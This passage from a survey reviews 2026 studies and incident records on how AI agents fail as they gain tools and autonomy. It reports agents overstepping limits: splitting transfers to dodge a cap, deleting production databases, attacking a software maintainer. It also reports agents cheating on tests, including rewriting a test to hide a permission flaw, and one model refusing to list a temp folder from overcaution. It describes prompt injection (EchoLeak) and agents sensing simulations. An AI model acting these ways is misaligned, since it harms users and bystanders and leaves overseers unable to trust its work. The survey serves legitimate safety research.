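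RobertM is right about the definition. In a reply published with RobertM's post, one of the paper's authors agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The author distinguished this from consistency within a run, meaning whether the errors in one transcript are consistent with each other. The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence" throughout.

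The distinction matters most for agents. If an agent builds a website in the wrong folder in three runs out of ten, its error-incoherence on that task is 0.7. In each of those three runs, it may have worked steadily from one false belief for twenty steps, even though the score suggests chaotic behavior.

Harmful behaviour raises the same difficulty. In UK AISI's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 attempted an attack in 60% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. If those rates were the same in every exercise, and a run without an attempted attack counted as correct, error-incoherence would be 0.40 for Mythos 5 and 0.93 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol's value would be higher only because it attempted attacks less often. The measure can't distinguish a momentary slip from a sustained effort, and the comparison with industrial accidents depends on that distinction.

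A second objection is to the comparison Hägele and colleagues draw between bias, or consistent error, and misalignment, in which a system pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. As RobertM points out, a model can also be consistently wrong because it lacks the ability to be right. The smallest models in the step-copying experiment missed their target because they couldn't follow the path, not because they were pursuing a different goal.

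The paper further divides bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers intended. Hägele and colleagues believe the second part was negligible in their tasks. They expect it to dominate where developers specify the objective badly, because the other sources of error shrink as models improve. Their advice to put more effort into research on badly specified goals is based on this argument rather than on their experiments, which contained almost no examples of the problem.

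Variance also combines different kinds of failure. An agent might overlook an instruction in one run, fail to look up a fact it needs in another, and settle a conflict between two rules differently in a third. All three add to the variance, but they need different fixes. HORIZON's categories could help separate them. Wang, Bai and colleagues ran each set of tasks three times but report the variation only for success rates, so it isn't clear whether an agent that fails the same task twice tends to fail in the same way.

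Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Very few of the possible systems that change over time consistently optimise a fixed goal, so they argue that we shouldn't expect AI to become one without considerable effort. RobertM answers with a rebuttal by Claude Opus 4.5, which argues that systems that produce grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produces them anyway. The rebuttal weakens the argument considerably, because companies already put great effort into making agents pursue long tasks reliably. It leaves open how those agents will still fail.

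In response to objections, Hägele and colleagues have changed their claims about model size more than their claims about task length. In the revised blog post accompanying their paper, they describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent and call the rise in scatter on long tasks their most robust finding. RobertM accepts that the paper could fairly have reported a result about task length. Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined correct answer, which limits what it can measure about open-ended goals.

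Neither study tests autonomy directly. HORIZON varies how many actions a task needs, and Hägele and colleagues compare shorter and longer reasoning or runs of actions. In both, the model works alone throughout. If a person reviewed a fifty-step task after every five steps, the task would be just as long, but the agent would have much less autonomy. The reviewer might catch a misread request early, or might approve it without noticing. Separating the effects of length and autonomy would require an experiment that keeps the tasks fixed and changes only how often a person steps in.

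## Does the same model fail differently when it can act?

The most direct way to test this is to give one model the same request and rules with and without tools. Any change in how often or in what way the model breaks a rule should then come from the tools. Comparing a chat benchmark with an agent benchmark can't settle the question, because the two usually also differ in their models, tasks and standards of success.

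Even a paired test doesn't fully isolate the effect of letting the model act, because describing the tools adds text to the prompt, and the researchers have to judge a sentence in one condition and an action in the other.

### A bank transfer with and without tools

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, ran such a test in a simulated bank. The bank's rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger payment to get around the cap. Two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, received the same prompts in three conditions:

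- **Text only:** the model had no tools, and the researchers checked whether its reply gave advice that broke the rules.
- **Tools with soft enforcement:** the model could make transfers, and the bank recorded violations but let them through.
- **Tools with hard enforcement:** the bank blocked prohibited transfers.

Some prompts were baseline requests. Others called the transfer an internal adjustment (ambiguity), required arithmetic first (complexity), claimed an administrator's authority, or described an emergency. Testing 50 prompts of each type on two models under three conditions gave 1,500 runs. The table shows how often each model broke the rules, counting blocked attempts as well as completed transfers.

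| Type of prompt | Llama, text only | Llama, tools | Mistral, text only | Mistral, tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Ambiguity | 0% | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Complexity | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

With tools, Llama broke the rules much more often on every type of prompt except emergencies, where the rise was small. Mistral's results are more mixed. It followed the rules on every baseline prompt, and in emergencies it broke them equally often with and without tools. The paper's abstract describes both models as perfectly compliant when limited to text, which is true only of Llama.

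Some kinds of violation appeared only with tools. In one example, the model was asked to transfer $2,000. When it could only respond in text, it refused and cited the limit. With tools and soft enforcement, it announced two separate transactions and sent $1,000 twice, although the rules prohibited splitting transfers this way. With hard enforcement, it tried to send the full amount and the bank stopped it. In other runs, the model worded its reply as a refusal while making a prohibited transfer, a contradiction that can't occur without tools.

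These failures are new in a taxonomy of symptoms. It is less clear whether they are new in a taxonomy of causes, because Mistral sometimes wrote about ways to break the rules without carrying them out, so a model evidently doesn't need a tool to come up with the idea of breaking a rule.

The text-only condition may also make the models look better than they are. A model with no way to transfer money can truthfully say "I cannot transfer $2,000" regardless of how it would treat the limit. A fairer control would ask the model to write the transfer command it would send, with no tool connected to execute it. If Llama wrote two commands for $1,000, the tools would have exposed a tendency it already had.

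Yu and colleagues also infer that enforcement hid about half of Llama's violations on the complexity prompts, because it attempted violations in 82% of cases and completed them in 41%. But the completed violations come from the soft condition, where the bank blocked nothing. The 41% figure is exactly half of 82%, as it would be if Llama broke the rules on 41 of the 50 prompts in each condition and the researchers divided the completed violations by all 100 runs. In that case, the gap comes from the experiment's design. Their general point still holds, since a record of completed harm would leave out every blocked attempt.

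The $2,000 transfer example is also puzzling. The researchers set the models to always choose their most probable output, and they say the two tool conditions looked identical to the model. The first action should therefore have been the same in both conditions, but the model split the payment in only one of them.

### The same tools with more deliberation

In Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The A-R Behavioral Space*, the same team gave models tools throughout and varied how much they had to think before using them. The setting was a simulated computer on which an agent could read files, write files and run Python code. The paper calls its three settings levels of autonomy:

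- **Direct:** the model responds immediately.
- **Planning:** the model writes a plan before it acts.
- **Reflection:** the model writes a plan and an explicit review of the security risks before it acts.

No person intervened in any of the three settings, so they differ in deliberation rather than autonomy and are better understood as three versions of a harness.

Each model received 100 requests, of which 10 were clearly legitimate and 30 were malicious. Another 30 were "dilemmas", which presented a potentially harmful action as necessary for a higher purpose, and the last 30 were grey cases, which resembled harmful requests but contained no stated bad intent. The table shows how often each model responded with a working tool call under direct action, planning and reflection, in that order.

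| Model | Malicious | Dilemma | Legitimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| deepseek-chat | 43%, 10%, 0% | 77%, 47%, 7% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Llama 3.1 | 3%, 7%, 7% | 43%, 20%, 13% | 100%, 60%, 40% |
| Mistral | 50%, 50%, 43% | 67%, 87%, 63% | 80%, 80%, 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20%, 30%, 7% | 53%, 57%, 40% | 80%, 100%, 100% |

Deliberation helped deepseek-chat, which acted on 13 of the 30 malicious requests when it responded directly, 3 after planning and none after reflection. It still carried out every legitimate request. But planning made Mistral more willing to act on dilemmas, and Qwen slightly more willing to act on malicious requests. In Llama, reflection replaced one kind of failure with another, making it so cautious that it acted on only four of the ten legitimate requests. In one case it refused to list the files in a temporary folder, saying this might be unauthorised.

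Mistral's small drop on malicious requests, from 50% to 43%, doesn't show greater caution either, because its refusals also fell, from 40% to 23%, over the same settings. In the remaining third of cases after reflection, it neither refused nor produced a working tool call. The sandbox ignored any call in the wrong format, so some of these cases may have been failed attempts to comply.

The samples are small, with one run per request, and a working tool call doesn't prove that the model completed the harmful task. Still, deepseek-chat's fall from 13 requests to none is too large to dismiss, and it happened with the tools unchanged. This complicates the bank study's conclusion that access to tools drives violations. Llama's violation rate might have been much lower if the harness had included an instruction to review the risks before each transfer. Mistral's results suggest that the same instruction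 would have done little for Mistral.

### Lower pass rates in government tests

Larger tests by government institutes suggest the same conclusion as the bank study, but they are not paired. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), bodies from nine jurisdictions, including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the UK, tested two unnamed models as agents. This part of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were malicious requests. In others the request was innocent, but it was easy to carry out unsafely, or a file or web page contained a hidden malicious instruction.

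The larger model passed about 46% of tasks on average, and the smaller one about 23%. In an earlier exercise that tested conversation, the highest pass rates were about 99%. The agents' best pass rates on any group of tasks, about 60% to 70%, were lower than the pass rate for the worst category in the conversational tests.

Seah and colleagues say this may be a sign that agents are harder to make safe, but caution against comparing the figures directly. The two exercises used different models, topics and amounts of data. The agents' pass rates also come from a single run, and translation errors broke some of the tools.

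The definition of a pass makes the comparison harder still. An agent could fail an innocent task by refusing it or by being unable to use the tools, and in English about 30% of innocent tasks ended in this second kind of failure. A low pass rate therefore reflects both unsafe behaviour and incompetence. An agent could also pass by mistake, as some stayed safe only because they copied a hidden malicious instruction as ordinary text without recognising it as an instruction.

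In at least seven English runs, the agents seemed to detect that they were in a simulation. One created a fake identity for a Social Security number application while advising people to use "such simulations responsibly". Its reasoning resembles that of the test agents that reached real systems, but its environment was simulated.

The exercise's organisers converted some tasks from chat benchmarks by changing a question such as "how can I do this" into "do this for me". Running both versions on the same models, with the same graders, would give a paired test like the one attempted in the bank study, but over a much wider range of tasks.

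### Does a failure profile belong to the model?

A rival view is that each model fails in its own characteristic ways wherever it runs. Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six models in *Guardian Agent Bench* on 580 scenarios involving calendars, email, customer service and other office work. They ran each model in LlamaIndex, LangChain and Vectara, which are commercial or open-source frameworks for building agents. A language model then sorted the faulty runs into five types. The three largest appear below, with ranges across the three frameworks.

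| Model | Missed a required tool call | Repeated a call | Chose the wrong tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 57% | 21% | 13–14% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55–56% | 21–22% | 13–15% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 52–55% | 20–21% | 13–14% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46–48% | 21–22% | 14–15% |
| Qwen3-Max | 37–40% | 29–32% | 14–15% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36–39% | 30–32% | 24–25% |

For a given model, the share of each failure type changed by at most about three percentage points between frameworks, while the share of missed calls differed by about 20 points between models. Naik and colleagues conclude that failure profiles are "model-intrinsic".

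They also argue that stronger models omit calls while weaker ones make the wrong calls, but their results fit this poorly. GPT-OSS-120B was one of the two weakest models overall but had nearly the same profile as GPT-5.2 Pro. Both come from OpenAI, so similar training may be a better explanation than strength. Claude Opus 4.5, which had the best overall score, falls between the two groups.

The stability across frameworks is good evidence that failure counts don't mostly reflect the researcher's choice of software. It is weaker evidence that failures don't depend on circumstances, because the model's input changed little. The model received the same instructions, tools and request in all three frameworks. The experiment also didn't vary the agent's permissions or how closely a person supervised it. All five failure types concern tool calls, so the scheme can't show whether a model has a similar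 mix of failures in conversation and as an agent.

Results changed more when the researchers changed what the harness did. They had another model review each proposed tool call and send back any objections. With this check, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 30 of the 151 scenarios it had failed in LlamaIndex and failed only 2 of the 429 it had passed. Adding safety instructions to the prompt raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 5.5 points but barely affected the stronger models. A model may well have a stable failure profile under fixed conditions and still fail much less often when those conditions change.

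### Old permissions in new tasks

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) came closer to varying autonomy itself by changing whether an agent believed it had to ask before acting. Many agents now write notes they can read in later sessions. In the experiment, a user asked an agent to do one of 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me." The agent finished the chore and wrote itself a note.

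The researchers then loaded the note into a new session with a far more serious task. In each scenario, an agent that looked around would find either a reason to consult the user or a problem it could detect by itself. In one, an agent given a note not to ask for confirmation sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in under 1% of runs. With one, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the set of tasks. The user had waived only the need for confirmation, but the agents also skipped safety checks that would not have bothered anyone. Although the chores all involved coding, the notes affected everyday tasks about as much as coding tasks.

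Part of the problem arises when the agent writes the note. In one note, Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". A language model rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said. But better notes wouldn't solve the whole problem, because agents also acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of runs when the researchers gave them the original conversation instead.

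In the levels proposed by Feng and colleagues, the user had meant to remain an approver for important decisions, but the note made them an observer. Nobody had changed the agent's tools or formal permissions. The rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, since the researchers designed the scenarios to expose the problem and loaded every note automatically. Nearly all the models were also from the Claude family.

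Liang and colleagues found the same problem in tasks where the model only gave an opinion. With notes it had made after users asked for kindness in distressing circumstances, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem 55% of the time, up from 21%. After users had complained about feedback that missed errors, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. In every case, the model applied a preference outside the situation it came from. This led to flattery or unfair criticism in conversation, and to an unchecked payment when the model had tools. These results are some of the best evidence that the same cause can produce different errors depending on whether a model can act.

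### Cheating on a task's checks

Many tasks for agents end with an automatic check, and an agent can pass the check without doing the work. Researchers usually call this reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent". UK AISI defines cheating more broadly, as any prohibited or out-of-scope action that serves as a shortcut to a goal, and doesn't use the label to imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) covers shortcuts such as skipping a verification step, inferring an answer from nearby metadata, and tampering with the functions that evaluate the work.

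Most of these failures require something the model can act on. A chat system can come close in text, for example by writing a program that just returns the expected answers to tests the user has pasted in. Sycophancy has a similar structure if one treats the user's approval as the check. But an agent can alter the check itself, and the user then learns nothing from a pass.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security startup Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

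The scores cover more than tampering with the scorer. Faisal also lists reaching a goal in a way that undermines it and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The deletion may have satisfied a check on free space, but it could also count as "excessive agency" in Microsoft's taxonomy, or as acting without grounding if the agent never checked who was using the file. Rates of cheating from different studies are comparable only if the studies count the same behaviors as cheating.

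Models fail at very different rates in the same scenarios, which fits the view that failures are a property of the model. But an agent's recent work can also greatly change how often it fails. In another experiment by Liang and colleagues, agents first completed ten legitimate repairs that required updating outdated tests for correct code. They then worked on programming tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, so they could pass only by cheating. Notes from the repairs raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but Claude Fable 5's rate went only from 18% to 19%.

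A further set of tasks reversed the original situation by giving agents a correct test that exposed a broken safeguard. In one task, a faulty permission check gave administrator rights to unknown users. Agents with notes hid this defect in 33 of 60 runs, and agents without notes hid it in none of 15. In 30 of those 33 runs, the agent rewrote the test to require that the program let an unknown user delete things. Across this set of tasks, most agents that hid a defect did so by changing the expected result to match the code, which had been the right repair ten times before. This is cheating by Efroni's definition, though the agent may only have been following a habit.

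Agents also pick up cheating from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. When agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough and had no earlier work to look at, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's successful cheat, 94% did. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with no earlier work to look at. Of the agents that had previously seen a cheat succeed, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. A model's cheating rate when it works alone may therefore be a poor guide to what it does in a team.

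## What do incidents in deployed systems show?

Controlled comparisons can isolate the effect of giving a model tools, but they take place in simulated banks and offices. Public incident records cover real users and losses, but only include failures that somebody noticed and wrote about. Wang, Zhu and colleagues used such records to study how failures change with autonomy. Every failure mode in their taxonomy occurs at both low and high autonomy. They argue that autonomy instead changes the form a failure takes, how far the harm spreads and whether anyone can undo it.

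### From 3,754 records to 12 failure modes

The incidents come from two public repositories, AIAAIC (2,249 records) and the AI Incident Database (1,505), which rely mainly on news reports. To find incidents involving agents, the researchers retrieved those involving any of 98 agent products they had listed, took every incident tagged "agentic", and searched titles for "agent" and "bot". This produced 979 records, or 950 without duplicates.

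They then read the news reports behind each record and excluded 255. Of these, 135 didn't involve an agent by their definition, 52 involved no actual failure or harm, and 68 involved a failure that didn't arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it. That left 695 incidents. A sample of the records the search had passed over suggests the search missed roughly 230 more, though the missed incidents in the sample all fit existing failure modes.

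The collection may also count some incidents twice. Among incidents with "agent" in the title, the researchers found that 6 of 30 appeared in both repositories. The same overlap across all 979 records would have produced about 160 duplicates, but they removed only 29. Incidents without "agent" in the title may overlap less.

The researchers sorted the incidents into two bands by the user's role when the failure happened. In the low-autonomy band (453 incidents), the user was involved in each contribution the system made. In the high-autonomy band (242 incidents), the agent led the work while the user delegated, approved or observed. On the five-level scale by Feng and colleagues, the low band roughly covers operators and collaborators, and the high band covers the other three levels. The high band therefore includes both users who approved a plan in advance and users who saw only a summary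 afterwards, although only the first group had a chance to prevent the failure.

Two researchers developed the failure modes by describing what had gone wrong in 200 randomly chosen incidents and grouping similar descriptions. They revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds. The table gives the number of incidents with each mode in each band and, in brackets, their share of the band's incidents. One incident can have several modes.

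| Stage | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | People don't know they are dealing with an AI, or in what capacity it acts | 63 (14%) | 25 (10%) |
| | Unclear provenance | People can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 184 (41%) | 40 (17%) |
| | Limited visibility | Users can't see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 19 (4%) | 19 (8%) |
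| | Insufficient control | Users can't easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
| | Boundary violation | The agent goes beyond what the user thought they had delegated | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or other people | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| | No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but too late to stop it | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
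| | Intervention or handoff failure | Somebody tries to stop the agent or take over, and it doesn't work | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| | No effective repair | People can't undo or correct the result, or get redress | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | The agent moves away from its role or from what the user wants | 43 (9%) | 13 (5%) |
| | Overextension of delegated authority | Permission given for one purpose carries over to others | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
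| | Unhealthy dependency | People come to rely on the agent for support, judgement or supervision | 49 (11%) | 5 (2%) |

Raw counts can mislead even as a description of the collection. Boundary violations appear in the same share of incidents in the low-autonomy and high-autonomy bands, but the low-autonomy count is almost twice as high because that band contains almost twice as many incidents.

### Four modes at low and high autonomy

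**Unclear provenance.** In a low-autonomy case, ChatGPT invented newspaper articles and attributed them to real Guardian reporters. Anyone who doubted an article could look for it on the newspaper's website. In a high-autonomy case, Amazon created product listings for independent retailers by copying material from their websites without their knowledge. Some listings had AI-generated pictures, or prices and stock that didn't match the retailer's site. They looked like ordinary listings, so shoppers had no obvious reason to check them.

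**Boundary violation.** A student asked Playground AI, an image generator, to make her headshot look more professional. It lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. The result was offensive, but she could discard it. In the high-autonomy band, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 with his card. In another case, a volunteer who maintained a software project rejected an agent's code because an AI had written it. The agent, which he had never asked to do anything, looked up information about him and published a post accusing him of discrimination.

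No one intervened in time to prevent either of these failures. In the low-autonomy case, Apple Intelligence condensed BBC alerts into a notification that a darts player had won the championship, although the final had not yet taken place. In the high-autonomy case, a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, in about nine seconds. The agent used an access token that the company had issued for managing web domains but that also allowed deletions. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

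This mode has the most lopsided counts of the twelve after adjusting for the size of each band. This is partly due to its definition, since a user who takes part in every step will usually have a chance to stop the next one. The Apple case barely fits the low band because nobody reviewed the notification before it went out.

Some failures could not be effectively repaired. Microsoft Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. Microsoft removed the claim, but it returned after three days. Among high-autonomy systems, Google's coding agent Antigravity was supposed to clear one project's cache but deleted an entire drive partition. Its command bypassed the recycle bin, and recovery mostly failed. Another agent, while testing what it could do with a gym's booking system, removed a stranger from a waiting list and couldn't put them back.

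Early reports can make a loss look more permanent than it is, as with the family photos that Claude Cowork deleted.

### Does the form really change?

These cases make the claim plausible. For each failure mode, Wang and colleagues read the low- and high-autonomy cases separately, described the usual pattern in each set, and compared the descriptions. They didn't count how many incidents at each level of autonomy harmed outsiders or couldn't be undone, so the evidence on reach and reversibility consists of examples.

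Some examples also contradict this pattern. The German journalist was an outsider harmed by a failure in the low-autonomy band. Several deaths are also in that band, including that of a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment who died while travelling to meet a chatbot that had told him it was real. Low autonomy evidently doesn't keep harm small or reversible. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that agents can cause such harm without a person carrying out the last step.

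The finding that all 12 modes occur in both bands is weaker than it sounds, because the modes are broad. "Boundary violation" covers an altered photograph, an unwanted purchase and a public attack on a volunteer. It also covers a Snapchat chatbot that denied knowing a user's location and then named the nearest McDonald's. The researchers originally put cases like the chatbot's in a separate category, for users who couldn't tell what an agent had access to, but later merged that category into "boundary violation". With narrower categories, some would probably have appeared in only one band.

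About two-thirds of the incidents were also low-autonomy, so the modes were based mostly on those. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and call the presence of every mode in both autonomy bands "a property of the taxonomy rather than a claim about agents".

They also conclude that the same model can fail differently on the same task depending on how it is deployed. That is probably true, but incident records can't show it, because no two incidents involve the same model doing the same task. The cases do show that a safeguard can fail along with the agent. Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated permissions, which let it bypass the two-person approval normally required for changes to live systems. It then took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

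The paper also makes the stronger claim that lowering autonomy changes which form of a failure a deployment produces, but not whether it produces one. The records can't support this, because they would look much the same if high-autonomy systems failed ten times as often per task as low-autonomy ones but people used them for a tenth as many tasks.

### Why the counts can't give rates

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that an incident count combines three quantities:

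recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × chance that a harm gets recorded

Two systems can have the same number of recorded incidents even if one causes harm ten times as often per use. For an invented example, suppose that people use a chat system 10 million times and it causes harm once in 10,000 uses, or 1,000 times. If 1% of those harms are recorded in a database, it will contain 10 incidents involving the chat system. Suppose also that people use an agent 100,000 times and it causes harm once in 1,000 uses, or 100 times. If 10% of those harms are recorded, the database will also contain 10 incidents involving the agent. For most systems, nobody outside the company knows the real numbers.

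A case enters an incident database only if somebody detects the harm, attributes it to AI, keeps a record and discloses it, and the database then picks up the report and judges it to be within its scope. If four-fifths of cases met each of these six conditions, about a quarter would enter the database. If half did, 1 in 64 would.

Journalists are much more likely to cover a sudden failure, such as a founder losing a database in nine seconds, than a slow harm. According to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce a single event that anyone could report. The five high-autonomy cases of dependency in the table may therefore be a poor guide to how often people stop checking an agent's work. Differences in visibility may also affect the contrast between research papers and GitHub reports.

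The record also depends on who reports incidents. The AI Incident Database relies on submissions, and Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of them. Its editor, Daniel Atherton, told Time that journalists cover only a subset of incidents and that some of those never reach the database. He writes in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) that a cluster of new entries from Kosovo came partly from his decision to work backwards through local news there. He put 11 of the 148 incidents added between May and July in a group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, but warned against reading such groupings as frequencies.

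The two bands also differ in more than autonomy, since the incidents span 2016 to 2026 and the high-autonomy ones mostly involve newer products. Many of the systems aren't language model agents. The low band includes an Amazon Alexa that played loud music at 2 a.m. In the high band, the main example of dependency is a driver who died in 2016 while using Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. Wang and colleagues define an agent broadly enough to include both, but evidence about Autopilot can't show that a failure mode occurs in language models.

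Some assignments to the bands are also questionable. In the study's table, the main high-autonomy example of unclear provenance is GitHub Copilot, because of a 2022 lawsuit alleging that it reproduced other people's code without attribution. At that time, Copilot suggested code that a programmer could accept or reject, which sounds more like the definition of low autonomy.

### When a trend comes from the reports

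Another collection shows how an apparent effect of autonomy can come from the way failures become public. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 public records of failures and security flaws in agents and similar systems. In 336 of them, a generative AI system took some action. Among these, somebody suffered actual harm in 8% of the records involving assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems.

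The middle column below covers flaws that researchers demonstrated or reported to the company responsible. The last column covers real attacks and accidents.

| Autonomy | Harm in all records | Harm in researchers' reports | Harm in attacks and accidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 1 of 76 | 6 of 7 |
| Needs approval | 2 of 25 (8%) | 0 of 23 | 2 of 2 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 0 of 117 | 40 of 52 |
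| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 2 of 26 | 30 of 33 |

Researchers usually report a flaw before it has hurt anyone. Their reports make up 92% of the records for assistants but only 44% of those for fully autonomous systems, and that gap accounts for most of the difference in harm. Among attacks and accidents, the share of records with harm is high at every level of autonomy and doesn't rise steadily. For the full registry, Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares as if every level had the same mix of reports, and got 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%.

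That adjustment can't rule out a real effect of autonomy, because it relies on very few attacks and accidents among systems that need approval. One website supplied 75 of the 336 records, and leaving it out raises the overall share of records with harm from 24% to 31%. Kumar and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest, since they work for a company that sells agent-security products, but they decline to draw the alarming conclusion that the raw figures suggest.

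### What a complete log adds

Public records also rarely contain enough information to identify a cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that they lack logs of what the agent did, details of the system, and information about its tools. The paper's example is EchoLeak, a flaw that let an email with hidden instructions make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal private data. The model may have treated the hidden instructions as the user's, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. A taxonomy of causes would class these as different failures, but the public accounts fit both. Investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's written reasoning to tell which one occurred.

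Wu (2026) had access to such records as the owner of the system studied in *When Errors Become Narratives*. The system was a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs on one Mac, such as summarising notes and news, and sent the results over WhatsApp and Discord. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something had failed while every automated check looked normal. At least 28 times in these incidents, an error signal existed but never reached a person in usable form.

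| Class | Incidents | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quirks of the environment | 1 | A script works on the development machine but not on the Mac |
| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | The code looks for a file where the live system doesn't keep it |
| Lost or diluted errors | 5 | "Quota exhausted" reaches the owner as "502: Bad Gateway" |
| Fabrication | 4 | A model turns error messages into news |
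| Skipped steps and faulty diagnosis | 8 | Nobody schedules a finished job, so it never runs |

The failures stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days. People found about 70% of them by noticing something odd in the assistant's messages. The system had 4,286 automated tests, but the study can't measure how useful they were, because its 22 incidents include only failures that the tests missed.

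Wu traces one fabrication from start to finish:

1. A malformed character in some collected text cut short a request to a language model, and the server returned an error.
2. A logging function printed the error where the script expected the model's answer, so the script saved the error message as if it were a result.
3. In the next stage, a model looked for themes in the saved results and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened.
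4. The assistant sent the analysis to its owner as a routine digest.

A public database would probably have described this as an AI inventing news. That describes the symptom accurately, and the digest was a confabulation by any of the broader definitions. The log also records the fault, a malformed character, and the error, a file full of server messages. The most important repair was to send error messages to a separate channel, which took a one-line code change and no change to the model.

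Wu concludes that the model did what its training had prepared it to do and blames the system. But the model contributed too, since a more careful one could have replied that its input consisted of error messages. The contributions of both the harness and the model are visible only in the log.

In another incident, the model call for a weekly review failed, so a backup script sent some leftover headings as if they were the review. The output passed casual inspection for weeks. No model wrote the text, but anyone judging from the message alone would have blamed the model. The system's status file would have seemed to confirm that mistake, because the script recorded that a model had written the review.

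Logs can be wrong too. The 60-day failure was a backup that the operating system had blocked for lack of permission. It had also blocked some of the diagnostic tools Wu used to investigate, which returned nothing, and the system recorded the empty results as normal.

The study covers one assistant with an unusually attentive owner. Wu classified the incidents with Claude, which also helped run the system and write the paper, and they used no independent annotators. The study leaves out failures that nobody had noticed by the time it ended, so some may have gone unnoticed for more than 60 days. All the incidents come from a system that ran largely by itself, so there is no low-autonomy group for comparison. Wu reports only the incidents and not the successful runs, which makes it impossible to calculate a failure rate.

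Some of the missing information could be collected without private logs. Wu suggests that incident reports state how long a failure stayed hidden and who noticed it. Wang and colleagues would add the level of autonomy, the number of actions since a person was last involved, whether there was a checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the result, and who was harmed. With those fields, researchers could at least count how many recorded failures in each autonomy band were irreversible.

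## Do annotators agree on which failure they are looking at?

Two annotators who read the same agent run usually agree on whether something went wrong, and often on where. They agree less on what kind of mistake it was, which is a problem for any claim that the types of failure change with autonomy.

Two of HORIZON's published examples show how this happens. A robot has to put a block in a bowl of a different colour and puts it in a matching bowl instead. Wang and colleagues label this an "instruction" failure because the robot didn't take in the word "mismatching". They label almost the same case a "false assumption" because the robot assumed it was doing the more common matching task. An annotator who sees a red block in a red bowl could defend either label.

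### From open coding to a frozen codebook

Most teams follow roughly the same procedure. Li and colleagues, who classified failures from research papers and GitHub, describe it in the most detail.

1. **Open coding.** Annotators read a sample of cases without preset categories and write down what went wrong in each.
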